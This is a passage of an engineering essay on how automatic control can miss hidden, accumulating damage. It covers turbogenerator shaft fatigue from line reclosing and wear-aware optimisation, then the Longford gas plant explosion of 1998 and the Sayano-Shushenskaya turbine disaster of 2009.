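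In the 1970s engineers began to calculate what this did to shafts. Joyce, Kulig and Lambrecht concluded in *The Impact of High-Speed Reclosure of Single and Multi-Phase Systems Faults* (1980) that the stresses could exceed the endurance limit of some parts and cause damage that accumulates over a machine's life. Berdy, Brown and colleagues gave figures in *High-Speed Reclosing System and Machine Considerations*. They worked for General Electric, which built turbines and sold the relays that their paper proposed as a remedy.

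In one example, a large generator was close to a short circuit on all three phases of a line. The torque in one section of its shaft swung through almost 3 per unit, where 1 per unit is the torque at the machine's rating. The swing had barely shrunk when the line reconnected 25 cycles later. Reconnection added little if the fault had cleared, but if the fault was still there, the swing rose to between 5 and 6 per unit with the worst possible timing. Across seven large units, the worst single incident used up as much as 100 per cent of a shaft's fatigue life, which in these studies is the point where a crack starts, so the shaft may run for some time afterwards.

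Such incidents require a severe, persistent fault near the station and a reconnection at a bad moment. To estimate how likely that was, Bowler, Brown and Walker (1980) ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating a calculation many times with random values for the type and place of each fault, the timing of the breakers and the strength of the shaft. Berdy and colleagues reported the results for the most heavily stressed machine in the group. At the assumed rate of 4 faults a year per 100 miles, its 120 miles of line would have about 190 faults in 40 years, about six of them three-phase. They set aside 30 per cent of the shaft's life for other events and calculated the chance that reclosing would use more than the remaining 70 per cent.

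| Reclosing practice | Chance of using more than 70 per cent of shaft life in 40 years |
|---|---|
| Both ends at high speed after every fault | 21% |
| High speed only after the less severe types of fault | 0.9% |
| Far end first, station end only if the fault has gone | 0.1% |
| Both ends after 10 seconds | 0.03% |

Low damping explains why the 10-second delay helps so much. At a damping ratio of 0.1 per cent, a 20 Hz twisting oscillation loses only 5 per cent of its size in 25 grid cycles but more than 70 per cent in 10 seconds. With an exponent of 5, a second, equal shock at the worst moment would do 28 times the damage of a single shock if it came after 25 cycles, but about 3.5 times if it came after 10 seconds.

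Engineers also disagreed about whether fast reclosing was right for the grid. Some utilities already waited 10 seconds or longer and had seen no loss of reliability. Others considered reclosing within a second important for keeping the network stable if several lines tripped at once. Berdy and colleagues showed a case in which fast reclosing instead made a generator lose stability. The generator would have stayed in step with the grid, but the line reconnected into a fault that had not cleared.

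Physical evidence of damage is scarcer than calculations of it. EPRI sent a survey to about 110 people at utilities and power stations and received answers from seven nuclear plants, most of which reported no damage from the events they described. EPRI still believes there has been more damage than it could list, because no formal system collects such reports and many companies repair shafts without establishing why they cracked.

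The clearest case of slow damage comes from the Dresden nuclear plant near Chicago. In October 2004, inspectors investigating a change in vibration found a crack about 33 centimetres long in the generator shaft of a unit that had entered service in 1971. They then found a similar crack in its sister unit. It appeared that the cracks had grown slowly most of the time, but that a few large overloads had extended them much further. The shafts' shape made them more vulnerable than newer ones, and experts could not agree which grid disturbances were responsible. Laborelec's *Torsional vibrations* (2020) describes operators who believed their shaft was running smoothly, although it had been twisting excessively under very specific conditions for almost ten years.

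In the United States, deregulation of the electricity industry made this hidden fatigue harder to discover. Separate organisations came to run the lines and the power stations, and they exchanged less information about disturbances, so the company that chose the reclosing time might never learn how its choice had affected the shaft.

### A limit for planned switching

Operators also switch lines on purpose, for example for maintenance, and have time to calculate the effects first. The *IEEE Screening Guide for Planned Steady-State Switching Operations* (1980), from a working group of the electrical engineers' professional body, gave them a simple test. A planner uses an ordinary grid simulation to find ΔP, the sudden change in a generator's power that the switching would cause. If ΔP is no more than half the generator's rating, the effect on the machine should be negligible. If it is larger,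 the operation needs a detailed study. The guide is a planning tool and states that it does not aim to restrict operation.

A step within the limit should use less than 0.01 per cent of a shaft's life. Even at 0.01 per cent each, it would take 10,000 operations to use all of it, or 250 a year for 40 years. The guide includes no count of earlier operations, but none is needed as long as there are far fewer than 10,000 and the shaft has settled before each one. If two operations that would each use 0.01 per cent alone came in phase, the pair could use 0.32 per cent instead of 0.02, assuming an exponent of 5. The limit does not apply to faults or high-speed reclosing, where shocks arrive close together.

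The design standard for generators has a similar gap. It requires a machine to survive a short circuit at its terminals, and designers have used this as the minimum strength for the whole shaft. In EPRI's simulations of reclosing, every case could, with unlucky timing, twist at least one section of the shaft harder than the terminal short circuit did. Engineers had generally assumed that reclosing was acceptable on any line not directly connected to the station, but when the line was one substation away, the torque in one section was 80 per cent higher than in the terminal short circuit. A shaft that met the standard could therefore still be exposed to a greater load from two milder shocks.

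### Measuring the wear

A torsional relay protects a shaft while it is oscillating. It measures small variations in shaft speed, usually at a toothed wheel, and picks out the natural frequencies. If the twist becomes too large or keeps growing, the relay disconnects the generator, which breaks the loop between current and shaft. Disconnection also uses up some of the shaft's life. EPRI includes the sudden loss of a generator's load among the events that can use more than 1 per cent of it.

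A shaft stress monitor keeps a record of accumulated fatigue, which the switching checks lack. *Assessing Torsional Vibrations in Turbogenerators by means of modern Sensor- and Monitoring-Technologies* (Nordmann, 2026) describes how it works. Sensors measure the twist or stress at a few places, and a model of the shaft converts the readings into stress at the weakest points. A procedure called rainflow counting sorts the irregular record into separate cycles, and Miner's rule adds up their damage. The monitor stores the share of the shaft's fatigue life that each event used, so engineers can estimate how much remains.

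Manufacturers measure different things. Siemens measures stress directly, with magnetic sensors that do not touch the shaft, and notifies operators when the stress reaches 50 and 75 per cent of a limit based on the strength of the steel. Siemens designed these levels to detect subsynchronous resonance and expects other electrical faults to stay below them. Many smaller events could therefore use up a shaft's life without triggering a notification, so the levels cannot replace a fatigue count. General Electric measures speed at one end of the shaft and calculates the rest. At a 1,300-megawatt nuclear plant, this method detected vibrating turbine blades more than 25 metres from the sensor. Nordmann objects that a single sensor will probably miss any pattern of twisting in which that end of the shaft stays still.

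He proposes a digital twin, a simulation of the shaft that runs alongside the real machine. It compares the predicted vibration with the measured vibration and adjusts its model until they agree. A difference could come from either an unexpected force or a change in the shaft, so the twin has to adjust its estimates of both. If it accounted for the effect of a crack by increasing the estimated disturbance from the grid, its model of the shaft would be wrong even though its predictions matched the measurements. The twin has worked in simulated cases, and the Olkiluoto 3 reactor in Finland already has the sensors needed for a first trial.

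Researchers also disagree about whether such measurements can reveal a worn shaft. Nordmann lists a growing crack among the possible causes of a shift in natural frequency. Huster and colleagues consider torsional vibration practically insensitive to changes in the shaft's condition and therefore unsuitable for judging it, although their example is a minor imbalance. If they are right about cracks as well, a monitor can calculate the damage a shaft should have suffered but cannot confirm it, so engineers still have to stop the machine and inspect the shaft.

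### Control that includes wear

Nordmann's monitor can recommend a lower load when a shaft has had too much stress. Health-aware control goes further by giving the optimiser the wear estimate before it chooses a command. The optimiser can then either subtract the cost of the wear from the expected profit or keep total wear below a fixed limit. Engineers use the same approach for batteries, which age faster under some patterns of charging, and for wind turbines.

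An invented example shows what the estimate does. A power station earns $100 per megawatt for one rapid change of output a day, up to 100 megawatts. A change of 100 megawatts uses a thousandth of the life of a $10 million shaft, so it costs $10,000 in wear, which is exactly what it earns. The damage varies with the fifth power of the change. If s is the change as a fraction of 100 megawatts, the daily profit in dollars is

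10,000 (s − s⁵)

This is highest when 5s⁴ = 1, which makes s about 0.67. An optimiser with the correct wear figure therefore chooses 67 megawatts, and the shaft lasts about 20 years. Now suppose its wear figure is half the true value.

| Optimiser | Daily change (MW) | Shaft life it predicts (years) | True shaft life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores wear | 100 | none | 2.7 |
| Subtracts the cost of wear, right figure | 67 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
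| Subtracts the cost of wear, half the true figure | 80 | 17.2 | 8.6 |
| Keeps to a 20.5-year wear budget, half the true figure | 77 | 20.5 | 10.2 |

Even with the wrong figure, both versions are much better than ignoring wear. The fixed budget is less sensitive to the error. Halving the figure doubles the true rate of damage under a budget, but multiplies it by about 2.4 when the optimiser weighs wear against profit, because the lower figure also leads the optimiser to accept more estimated wear.

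The mistake would barely show in the accounts, because with the wrong wear figure the station still makes about $4,770 a day after the true cost of wear, only 11 per cent less than the $5,350 it could have made. The danger comes from the maintenance schedule. If the station plans to replace the shaft after 15 years because the optimiser predicts a life of 17, the shaft will reach the end of its expected life more than six years before the replacement. Inspecting the shaft every few years would give the station a chance to find a crack before the shaft fails, provided that the inspection dates do not depend on the same wear figure.

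## Longford, 1998: hot oil restarted into a chilled heat exchanger

At Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, Australia, the hidden state was the temperature of a steel heat exchanger, which fell by almost 150 degrees in about an hour. On 25 September 1998, workers restarted the flow of hot oil while the exchanger was still cold, and it broke open. The escaping gas caught fire. The accident killed Peter Wilson and John Lowery and injured eight others.

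The state government appointed a Royal Commission, which reported in June 1999. The Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, completed in 2002, relies on the Commission's findings and quotes them at length.

### How a hot vessel filled with cold liquid

Gas Plant 1, which opened in 1969, used oil to remove ethane, propane and heavier substances from natural gas. Chilled gas rose through two tall vessels called absorbers, while "lean oil", a liquid similar to aviation kerosene, ran down through the gas and picked up these substances. The oil, now "rich", went to a distillation column that drove off the lightest gases. A heat exchanger, GP905, heated the bottom of this column. Rich oil flowed through its tubes, and hot lean oil on its way back to the absorbers flowed around them, entering at 230°C and leaving at 120°C. The plant therefore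 depended on lean oil both to clean the gas and to keep GP905 warm.

Chilling the gas also produced condensate, a cold, light liquid that collected at the bottom of the absorbers. An unusually large amount formed during the night before the accident. The valve that controlled the condensate's temperature had been faulty for at least ten days, so operators were adjusting a bypass by hand, and the condensate in one absorber reached -25°C, below its setpoint of -10°C. One automatic controller let more condensate out when the level rose, but another overrode it and reduced the outflow when the liquid further along the pipe fell below -3°C. The override kept the outflow low, so the level rose, passing the top of the instrument's range shortly before 6 a.m. Condensate then probably overflowed into the rich oil.

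The morning shift did not know this. At 7.30 the new control-panel operator had a colleague close the bypass, and within half an hour the absorber cooled from -18°C to -26°C.

The distillation column had meanwhile begun to carry liquid over into the lean oil circuit, for reasons the Commission could not establish. The extra liquid raised the level in a tank, and a level controller closed the valve feeding the tank. This reduced the flow through the pumps upstream, and at 8.19 a low-flow switch stopped them. The tank then drained, and about ten minutes later a low-level switch stopped the next set of pumps. Each of these automatic commands was correct on its own, since an overfull tank should take in less liquid and a pump can be damaged if it runs with too little, but together they cut off the heat to GP905.

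Gas kept arriving and forming condensate. Within about five minutes, the liquid flowing to the column was pure condensate, with no warm oil to heat it. In the Commission's simulation, GP905 had cooled to -20°C half an hour after the pumps stopped and to -48°C after an hour.

Operators tried repeatedly to restart the pumps. The Commission thought cold vapour had probably leaked back through a valve stuck partly open, leaving the pumps without enough liquid. The operators also didn't know how to bypass the low-flow switch during a start. At about 8.30 one of them noticed a leak from the neighbouring exchanger, GP922, whose joints had distorted as it cooled. Soon afterwards he saw ice on both exchangers. The supervisor decided to shut the plant down, and by about 11.15 no more gas or condensate was entering, but GP905 was still very cold and under pressure.

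Around noon, the supervisors decided to warm GP922 with oil to try to stop the leak. One of the pumps started at about 12.17, and some of the oil also entered GP905. At 12.25 a weld at the eastern end of GP905 cracked and that end tore open.

### Temperatures and times in dispute

The figure of -48°C comes from a simulation. Marsh (2023), in *Deethaniser Reboiler Catastrophic Failure*, gives -42°C. Spouge and Pitblado estimated that the liquid inside was at -45°C, and possibly as cold as -65°C, in *Consequence Modelling of the Hydrocarbon Fire at Longford, Australia, 25 September 1998*, a study that began as work for the Commission. They put the liquid's normal temperature at 176°C, but Marsh and the Victorian Coroner put the exchanger's normal temperature at about 100°C. These differences hardly affect the explanation, because laboratory tests found the steel completely brittle at -50°C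 and mostly brittle at -30°C.

The temperature of the restarted oil is also uncertain. Denham's *Handle with Care* puts it above 200°C, which is consistent with normal operation. But the supervisors had decided to restart the flow without lighting the heater, so the oil may have been cooler.

According to Spouge and Pitblado, about 10 tonnes of liquid escaped in roughly four seconds, and about 22 tonnes in all. The cloud drifted 170 metres to gas-fired heaters and ignited. Clarke (2000), in *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*, says this took 30 to 60 seconds. Spouge and Pitblado concluded from the witnesses' accounts that it took one to two minutes, although their model predicted that the cloud would reach the heaters in 26 seconds. During the delay, most of the surviving men near the exchanger crawled away.

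The fire burned for 53 hours beneath a junction of pipes that linked the site's three gas plants to the rest of the works, and the other two plants had to stop as well. According to Henzell's *20 years since the Longford explosion* (2018), Victoria had no gas supply for nine days and did not return to full supply for 19 days. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience estimates in *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* that the accident affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about A$1.3 billion.

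### Why cold steel breaks

Warm steel usually stretches before it breaks. The metal at the tip of a crack deforms, which blunts the crack and absorbs energy. Some steels lose this ability in the cold and can then fail by brittle fracture, in which a crack runs through the metal almost instantly. The pieces keep their shape and fit back together, like those of a broken glass.

To predict whether a crack will run, engineers compare two numbers. The stress intensity, K, measures how severely the load acts on the tip of the crack. For a shallow crack at the surface it is approximately

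K = 1.12 σ √(πa)

where σ is the stress in megapascals and a is the depth of the crack in metres. The toughness is the highest stress intensity the steel can withstand, and it falls as the steel gets colder. The crack runs when K exceeds the toughness. Both have the unit MPa√m.

Suppose a hypothetical vessel has a crack 5 mm deep. Its ordinary working stress of 150 MPa produces a stress intensity, K, of 21 MPa√m at the crack tip. If hot liquid warms one part of the vessel before the rest, the uneven expansion raises the stress to 350 MPa and K to 49. The vessel fractures if K exceeds the steel's toughness, which is 100 when warm and 35 when cold. It can therefore withstand its working stress when cold and uneven heating when warm, but not uneven heating when cold.

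| Condition of the vessel | Stress intensity (MPa√m) | Toughness (MPa√m) | Deepest crack it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, ordinary stress | 21 | 100 | 113 mm |
| Cold, ordinary stress | 21 | 35 | 14 mm |
| Warm, thermal stress | 49 | 100 | 21 mm |
| Cold, thermal stress | 49 | 35 | 2.5 mm |

(A depth of 113 mm is more than the thickness of most vessel walls, so the first row simply means that no realistic crack would run.)

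The vessel survives either the cold or the thermal stress, but not both. In normal running, K is 0.21 times the toughness. Cooling alone raises this ratio to 0.60, and uneven heating alone raises it to 0.49. Together they raise it to 1.40, because the cold reduces the toughness while the heating increases the stress, and the two effects multiply. As with the bracket and its two optimisers, adding the separate increases would hide the danger, since it gives a ratio of only 0.88.

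The Commission's investigators found the same combination in GP905. The fracture began at a weld defect that Henzell traces to the exchanger's construction in 1969, so the defect had survived almost 30 years of use. The investigators calculated that the internal pressure alone would not have broken the exchanger, even at -48°C. The extra stress came from the temperature difference between the warming shell and the cold end, and a difference of about 20 degrees would have been enough.

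Steel that cannot expand gains roughly 2.4 MPa of stress for each degree it warms, so 20 degrees corresponds to about 50 MPa. When cold, the invented vessel could take another 100 MPa before its crack ran. By this rough estimate, the real exchanger was closer to breaking than the invented one even before the oil arrived. For the same reason, cooler oil might not have helped.

### Whether the restart was correct

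Restarting the flow is the normal remedy when warm oil stops flowing, and it would have been the right one early that morning. The Commission concluded that GP905 would probably not have failed if the operators had restarted the pumps within a reasonable time.

An earlier incident helps estimate how long the operators had to restart the warm oil safely. On 28 August the plant had also lost its warm oil, but according to the Commission its vessels had not become brittle, which would have required temperatures below -27°C. If GP905 cooled steadily from -20°C to -48°C during the second half hour, it passed -27°C at about nine o'clock. A restart before then would have protected the exchanger, but the actual restart came more than three hours later and broke it.

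The ice was an ambiguous warning. It showed that the surface was below 0°C, but not whether it was below -27°C. Ice had also formed in the August incident, on pipes that were normally too hot to touch, and nothing had broken.

Two men at the site recognised at least part of the danger. Mike Shepard, a production coordinator, saw ice on the heat exchanger, GP905, after the restart and knew that a blow could shatter very cold steel. He radioed the control room to have a controller adjusted so that less oil would flow through the exchanger, but the operator misheard the controller's name. A few minutes later Shepard turned a switch near GP905 for the same purpose, and the exchanger ruptured at about that moment. A fitter named Vandersteen, who had learned about cold steel in the navy, looked at the equipment and left just before the rupture.

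The restart was locally correct only because the plant had no check against it. The current operating procedures did not cover a loss of lean oil. An outdated manual, the Red Book, had told operators to shut down the absorbers in that situation, but it did not explain why, and the plant no longer used it.

The main dispute at the inquiry was whether the operators should have known better. Esso blamed the whole accident on them, as Hopkins (2003) recounts in *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion*. The Commission answered that neither the operators nor their supervisors knew how dangerous a loss of warm oil was, because Esso had not trained them to recognise the danger. In 2001 a jury convicted the company of 11 breaches of safety law, and the judge fined it A$2 million and held it solely responsible.

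The Commission's explanation is more convincing. The people around GP922 that day had more than 200 years of combined experience at Longford, so carelessness by one or two people cannot explain why almost all of them missed the danger. Hopkins also calls the restart an operator error, but he traces it to decisions higher up in the company. He adds that the Commission had its own reason for calling poor training and missing procedures the "real causes", since these failures most directly made Esso legally liable.

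### Checks that relied on each other

Esso had planned a HAZOP of Gas Plant 1, the oldest of the site's three gas plants, and budgeted for it every year from 1995 to 1998, but never did it. In a HAZOP, a team asks what would happen if each flow, level or temperature departed from its intended value. Esso had completed HAZOPs of the other two plants. The Commission considered it "inconceivable" that a HAZOP of Gas Plant 1 would have missed the consequences of losing the warm oil.

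Hopkins says Esso postponed the review to save money, while Henzell says the company was working through its plants and had not reached this one. The Commission found no satisfactory explanation for the delay.

In 1994 a broader risk assessment of Gas Plant 1 left out hazards such as low temperature and loss of flow, partly because the team expected the HAZOP to cover them the following year. In 1996 Esso changed the interval between such assessments from three years to five, which moved the next one from 1997 to 1999. Each decision was easier to defend when another check was expected. As a result, nobody examined the hazard before September 1998.

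Esso had also moved its plant engineers to Melbourne, about two hours away, in 1992. The company argued that they could still follow the process through a data link. But the link carried readings only from the computerised controls, which covered about 30 per cent of the plant's instruments. The others recorded on paper charts, which operators threw away after use. Hopkins believes that an engineer on site would have warned against sending warm oil into the cold exchanger. That morning Wilson rang the plant manager, who told him to call Melbourne. Wilson called about the leak and left a message. The telephone was a weak substitute for an engineer on site because the staff did not know that the cold exchanger was the more urgent problem.

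Hopkins and Clarke differ on whether maintenance contributed to the accident. Clarke, summarizing the Commission's findings, writes that it did not. Hopkins includes the faulty temperature valve among the causes because it forced operators to use the bypass by hand. He argues that Esso gave such repairs a low priority because it measured safety by injuries that kept people off work, and a faulty valve was unlikely to cause a trip or fall.

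Hopkins draws the opposite conclusion to Perrow's from this long chain. If every link was necessary, breaking any one of them would have prevented the accident, so complexity provides many opportunities for prevention. His argument is persuasive for Longford, but the links are much easier to identify after an accident. A 1997 study of changes to the plant did find that condensate could overflow into the rich oil, but classed the problem as insignificant without examining its effect on vessels downstream.

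### What an automatic controller would have done

Suppose a program had run the oil circuit using only flow and level signals. Within seconds of the first shutdown, it would have detected zero oil flow, checked that there was enough liquid to pump, and sent a start command, which it would have repeated until a pump ran. If a pump had started before about nine o'clock, the program would probably have prevented the accident. If none had started until 12.17, it would have sent the same command as the supervisors did, and it could not have detected the ice.

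A temperature sensor on the steel would allow a rule that no hot oil enters while the metal is below its safe limit. *Cold Embrittlement and Thermal Stress* (2007), a safety bulletin from the American chemical engineering body CCPS, advises plants to know their equipment's lower temperature limit as well as its upper one, and to avoid large temperature differences within the equipment.

Even without the sensor, a program could detect from the flow signals that an exchanger was cooling, because cold liquid was entering it and warm oil was not. The program could then close the absorbers' outlets soon after the oil stopped, which is what the Commission said the operators should have done. If the cold flow continued for more than, say, 20 minutes, the program could also block any restart.

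That block would have to stay in force after the cold flow ended. The flow ended at about 11.15, but the steel was still dangerously cold an hour later. A program that checked only the current flows would have allowed the restart.

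## Sayano-Shushenskaya, 2009: automatic load sharing and a turbine's worn studs

At the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in southern Siberia, the hidden state was a ring of cracked steel studs that held down the cover of one turbine. An automatic system kept changing the turbine's output through the night of 16 August 2009, and at 8.13 the next morning the studs broke. Water from behind the dam threw the turbine and its generator out of their pit and flooded the hall, killing 75 people.

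The turbine's studs had probably been cracking for months, whereas the steel at Longford had been dangerously cold for only a few hours. The power station's instruments showed that the turbine was vibrating far too much.

### How the station came to regulate the grid

A grid has to match generation to consumption from moment to moment, or its frequency drifts. The American engineer Frank Hamill wrote in Water Power Magazine in 2010 that about 70 per cent of the load in eastern Siberia came from four aluminium smelters, whose demand can change abruptly. Hydroelectric stations adjusted their output to compensate. JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009), a Japanese summary of the official findings, puts the Bratsk station's normal share of this regulation at 80 per cent and Sayano-Shushenskaya's at 20 per cent.

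At 8.31 on the evening of 16 August, a fire at Bratsk cut its communication lines to the regional dispatch centre. According to Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster*, the dispatcher then ordered Sayano-Shushenskaya to take over from Bratsk, and its staff switched their load-sharing system into regulating mode. From then on, a program at the dispatch centre calculated how much power the station should produce. The load-sharing system divided this among the turbines, and each turbine's governor opened or closed the gates that admit water.

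At 11.14 the dispatchers had Unit 2 brought out of reserve and put straight into regulating mode. It became the lead unit, the one that responds first to a change in demand. They considered it the most reliable turbine at the station because it had recently had two months of repairs and been given a new governor. But the repairs had not fixed its vibration, and in early August the station had taken it out of service again because of it. Workers had welded its damaged runner (the wheel that the water turns) without rebalancing it, and they had apparently not removed the turbine cover, so the old studs stayed in place.

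Don Erpenbeck, a specialist in large turbines, thinks Unit 2 should have been the last to respond. Engineering New Zealand based *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022) on his lecture.

### Why the turbine shook in the middle of its range

Sayano-Shushenskaya had Francis turbines, in which water flows inwards through a ring of adjustable vanes called wicket gates, turns a runner with fixed blades, and leaves downwards through a passage called the draft tube. Because the blades are fixed, they suit only a narrow range of flows. At partial flow, the water leaves the runner still spinning and can form a rope-like vortex that swings around the centre of the draft tube and sends out pressure pulses, typically a few per second. Erpenbeck says that a turbine passing through this partial-flow range feels like an earthquake to people in the powerhouse.

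The limits for the station's turbines came from full-scale tests in the late 1980s. At the water level on the day of the accident they were as follows:

| Output of one turbine (MW) | Status |
|---|---|
| 0–265 | Allowed |
| 265–570 | Not recommended |
| 570–640 | Recommended |
| Above 640 | Forbidden |

The rough band covered almost half of the turbine's range, and the recommended band was only 70 MW wide. At eight o'clock on the morning of the accident, Unit 2 was producing 605 MW. A cut of just over 35 MW, less than 1 per cent of the station's output, was enough to put it in the rough band. Thirteen minutes later it was producing 475 MW, in the middle of the rough band.

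The station's output swung between 2,800 and 4,415 MW during the night, and Unit 2's load changed 12 times between midnight and 2.30. The unit passed through the rough band five times and failed during the sixth passage, according to Fedorov and Petrenya (2021), in *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС*. Both men served on official commissions after the accident. They count 210 crossings of the band under the load-sharing system, so such crossings had happened before that night.

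### Whether the system could have avoided the rough band

The station could have produced almost any total without leaving a turbine in the rough band. Six turbines were regulating that night. The group could deliver 1,140 to 2,340 MW with two turbines in the recommended band and four in the low band, or 1,710 to 2,715 MW with three in each. These ranges overlap, as do the ranges for the other splits, so the system could always have used a combination that kept all six out of the rough band, except while one was crossing it.

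Some crossings were unavoidable. If the three turbines on constant load produced 600 MW each, the regulating group would have had to cover a range of roughly 1,000 to 2,600 MW, and a swing from one end to the other would have required at least two turbines to cross. But any two of the six could have done it, so a system that took vibration into account could have kept Unit 2 at a steady output and moved turbines in better condition.

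The crossings could also be short. Hamill reports that the load-sharing system changed a turbine's output at 30 MW per second, which would take it through the band in about ten seconds. The low band also caused problems. Erpenbeck points out that at around 200 MW, where Unit 2 ran for much of the night, small vortices form between the blades and the turbine wastes 40 to 50 per cent of the water's energy.

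### The vibration and the studs

Engineers measured vibration as the full side-to-side movement of the turbine's bearing, and the limit was 160 micrometres. In the station's logs, the figure for Unit 2 quadrupled between 21 April and the accident, stayed above 600 micrometres for a long period, and reached 840 at the end, more than five times the limit. Other turbines reached up to 200, so Unit 2 may not have been the only one over the limit.

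Explanations for such strong vibration vary. Kurzin and Seleznev (2010), in *О механизме возникновения высокого уровня вибраций турбин Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС*, attribute it to natural oscillations of the water inside the turbine's passages, which can become unstable because water is slightly compressible. Kuznetsov, Yuldashev and Yuldashev (2021), in *Analytical-numerical analysis of closed-form dynamic model of Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant*, modelled the governor, turbine and generator as one system and found that their interaction could produce vibrations that simpler models of the parts had not shown. Either mechanism could affect any of the station's turbines, so neither explains by itself why Unit 2 vibrated so much more than the rest. The unbalanced runner and the new governor, which were unique to Unit 2 or at least recent there, are more likely reasons for the difference.

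Eighty studs, each 8 centimetres thick, fastened the turbine cover to a fixed ring. After the accident, investigators examined 49 of them and found fatigue cracks in 41. On average, the cracks had spread across about 65 per cent of a stud's cross-section before the rest of it broke. Six studs had undamaged threads, which suggests that their nuts had already come off.

The last night probably did only a small part of this damage. Unit 2 turned about 77,000 times between its start at 11.14 and the accident. If it had run for half of the days between its return in mid-March and the end of July, it would have turned about 14 million times. Even if each turn on the last night did ten times as much damage as an average earlier turn, the night would account for about 5 per cent of the total. This estimate treats each turn as one load cycle, which is only a rough approximation. So if the studs were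 going to fail from fatigue, choosing a different lead unit might only have postponed the failure, unless somebody stopped the turbine.

### Who knew about the vibration

The vibration readings apparently reached neither the load-sharing system nor the dispatcher. *Подвиг диспетчера* (2011), an article by the grid operator SO UPS, describes the dispatchers' screens as showing mainly the station's output and the state of its circuit breakers. When the output fell from 4,170 MW to almost nothing, one dispatcher wondered if the data link had failed. The dispatchers learned what had happened only when the station's shift supervisor reached them on a mobile phone.

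Accounts of the station's instruments conflict. Power Magazine reports that Unit 2's new vibration monitor was working, but that the station had not formally accepted it, so operators were not allowed to rely on it. The grid operator cites the official finding that there was no working vibration monitoring. Erpenbeck says operators turned off the alarms because they kept sounding. The load-sharing system does not receive a vibration signal in any of these accounts.

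The station's engineers knew about the vibration. Erpenbeck says that many of the dead belonged to a team investigating it. More than 100 people were working in the turbine hall that morning, compared with about 12 on a normal day.

The operators could also have intervened. According to Power Magazine, they could see that at 8.13 the load-sharing system had set Unit 2's output in the rough band, and they did not object. The system had been taking Unit 2 through the band all night, so another setpoint there would hardly have stood out.

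### The dispute over the cause

Rostekhnadzor, the Russian safety agency, concluded in a report published in October 2009 that long-term vibration had caused the studs to break from fatigue. Nobody seriously disputes that the studs had fatigue cracks, but there is disagreement over what finally lifted the cover.

Hamill objects that the studs should have carried little load while the turbine was running. He estimates that in normal operation the water pushes the runner down with about 7,500 tonnes of force. The cover carries this load and the weight of the machine. He concludes that the turbine must have shut down first. Its recorded output fell from 475 MW to zero at 25 seconds past 8.13.

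When a generator suddenly loses its load, the governor closes the wicket gates to stop the turbine from speeding up. Hamill thinks somebody may have adjusted Unit 2's governor to close them too fast, perhaps to make the turbine follow demand more quickly. The water already in the draft tube would have kept moving away from the runner, leaving a pocket of vapour behind it. After about two and a half seconds the water would have rushed back and struck the underside of the cover. The rise in pressure, expressed as a height of water, is

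ΔH = a ΔV / g

where a is the speed of a pressure wave in the water (900 metres per second), ΔV is the speed at which the water hits the cover (8.5 metres per second), and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The result is about 780 metres, almost four times the height of water behind the dam. Over the area of the cover it amounts to about 38,000 tonnes of force, for roughly a tenth of a second. Eighty sound studs would have broken at about 23,000 tonnes, so on these figures Unit 2 might have failed even with new ones.

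Hamill applies the same explanation to Units 7 and 9, which the accident also destroyed. Photographs suggest to him that both machines moved upwards and tilted. It is also very unlikely that the studs on three turbines would fail from fatigue on the same morning. He calls his conclusions speculative because he did not have full technical data for the station.

His theory depends on how fast the gates closed. He estimates that the water would separate only if a full closing stroke took less than about six seconds. Erpenbeck gives 10 to 15 seconds as typical. At 30 MW per second, the load-sharing system would have needed 21 seconds to take a turbine from full output to zero, so its commands alone did not require such a fast governor. Hamill had still found no record of the actual closing time when he wrote *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update* ten years after the accident.

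The same article reports other opinions about the cause. In March 2010, before Hamill published his theory, Erpenbeck rejected the idea that closing gates had caused a pressure surge, because other parts of the system should have prevented them from closing so fast. His later lecture nevertheless lists such a surge among the possible triggers. Representatives of RusHydro, the station's owner, told a conference in 2015 that long-term vibration, not a sudden blow, had destroyed the studs. Enes Zulovic, an engineer at Hydro Tasmania, thought Hamill's explanation was likely.

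Science First Hand's *The Symphony of Catastrophes* reports that geophysicists found no sign of a hydraulic blow in recordings from a nearby earthquake-monitoring station. They found small vibrations that began 2.7 seconds before the cover broke loose, and matched the first of these to the first nuts breaking off. The interval is close to the one Hamill calculated for the returning water, so the timing alone doesn't rule out his theory. But a blow of up to 38,000 tonnes should have been much easier to detect than a few breaking nuts.

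Units 7 and 9 are another problem for Hamill's explanation. According to Power Magazine, only Unit 5's wicket gates closed automatically, and Units 7 and 9 kept running while the hall flooded. If their gates stayed open, a fast closure could not have destroyed them. Unit 5's gates did close, yet it was repairable. Hamill argues, however, that overspeed or a short circuit would not have tilted the machines as the photographs show.

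Fatigue does not fully explain the failure either. If 65 per cent of each stud had cracked through and six studs had no nuts, the remaining steel could still have held about 7,400 tonnes. Hamill puts the steady upward force on the outer part of the cover at about 2,000 tonnes, and Erpenbeck says it could reach 6,500. Both figures are below 7,400, even before subtracting the machine's weight. However, the studs would not have shared the load equally. The most deeply cracked ones would have broken first and passed their load to their neighbours, as the seismic recording suggests. Erpenbeck considers fatigue the root cause but does not settle what triggered the failure, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion.

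How much the load commands contributed to the accident depends on which explanation is correct. If fatigue alone broke the studs, the commands added wear and sent the turbine into the rough band when it could no longer withstand running there. The load-sharing system did not track accumulated damage to the studs, so it could not take into account how close they were to failing. If Hamill is right, the individual commands mattered much less. The hidden state was then the closing speed of the gates, and any sudden loss of load at high output could have destroyed the turbine. Demand for quick regulation would still have contributed, but through a governor adjustment made months earlier.

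### Whether the commands were correct

The dispatcher's order was normal, since the grid needed regulation, Bratsk could not provide it automatically, and Sayano-Shushenskaya was already providing part of it. According to JEPIC's summary of the official findings, however, the task exceeded the station's ability to regulate. The dispatcher may also have had an alternative by the morning. One minute after the accident, the dispatch centre ordered Bratsk to raise its output from 2,300 to 3,200 MW, so Bratsk was running and could receive orders again, though perhaps only by telephone.

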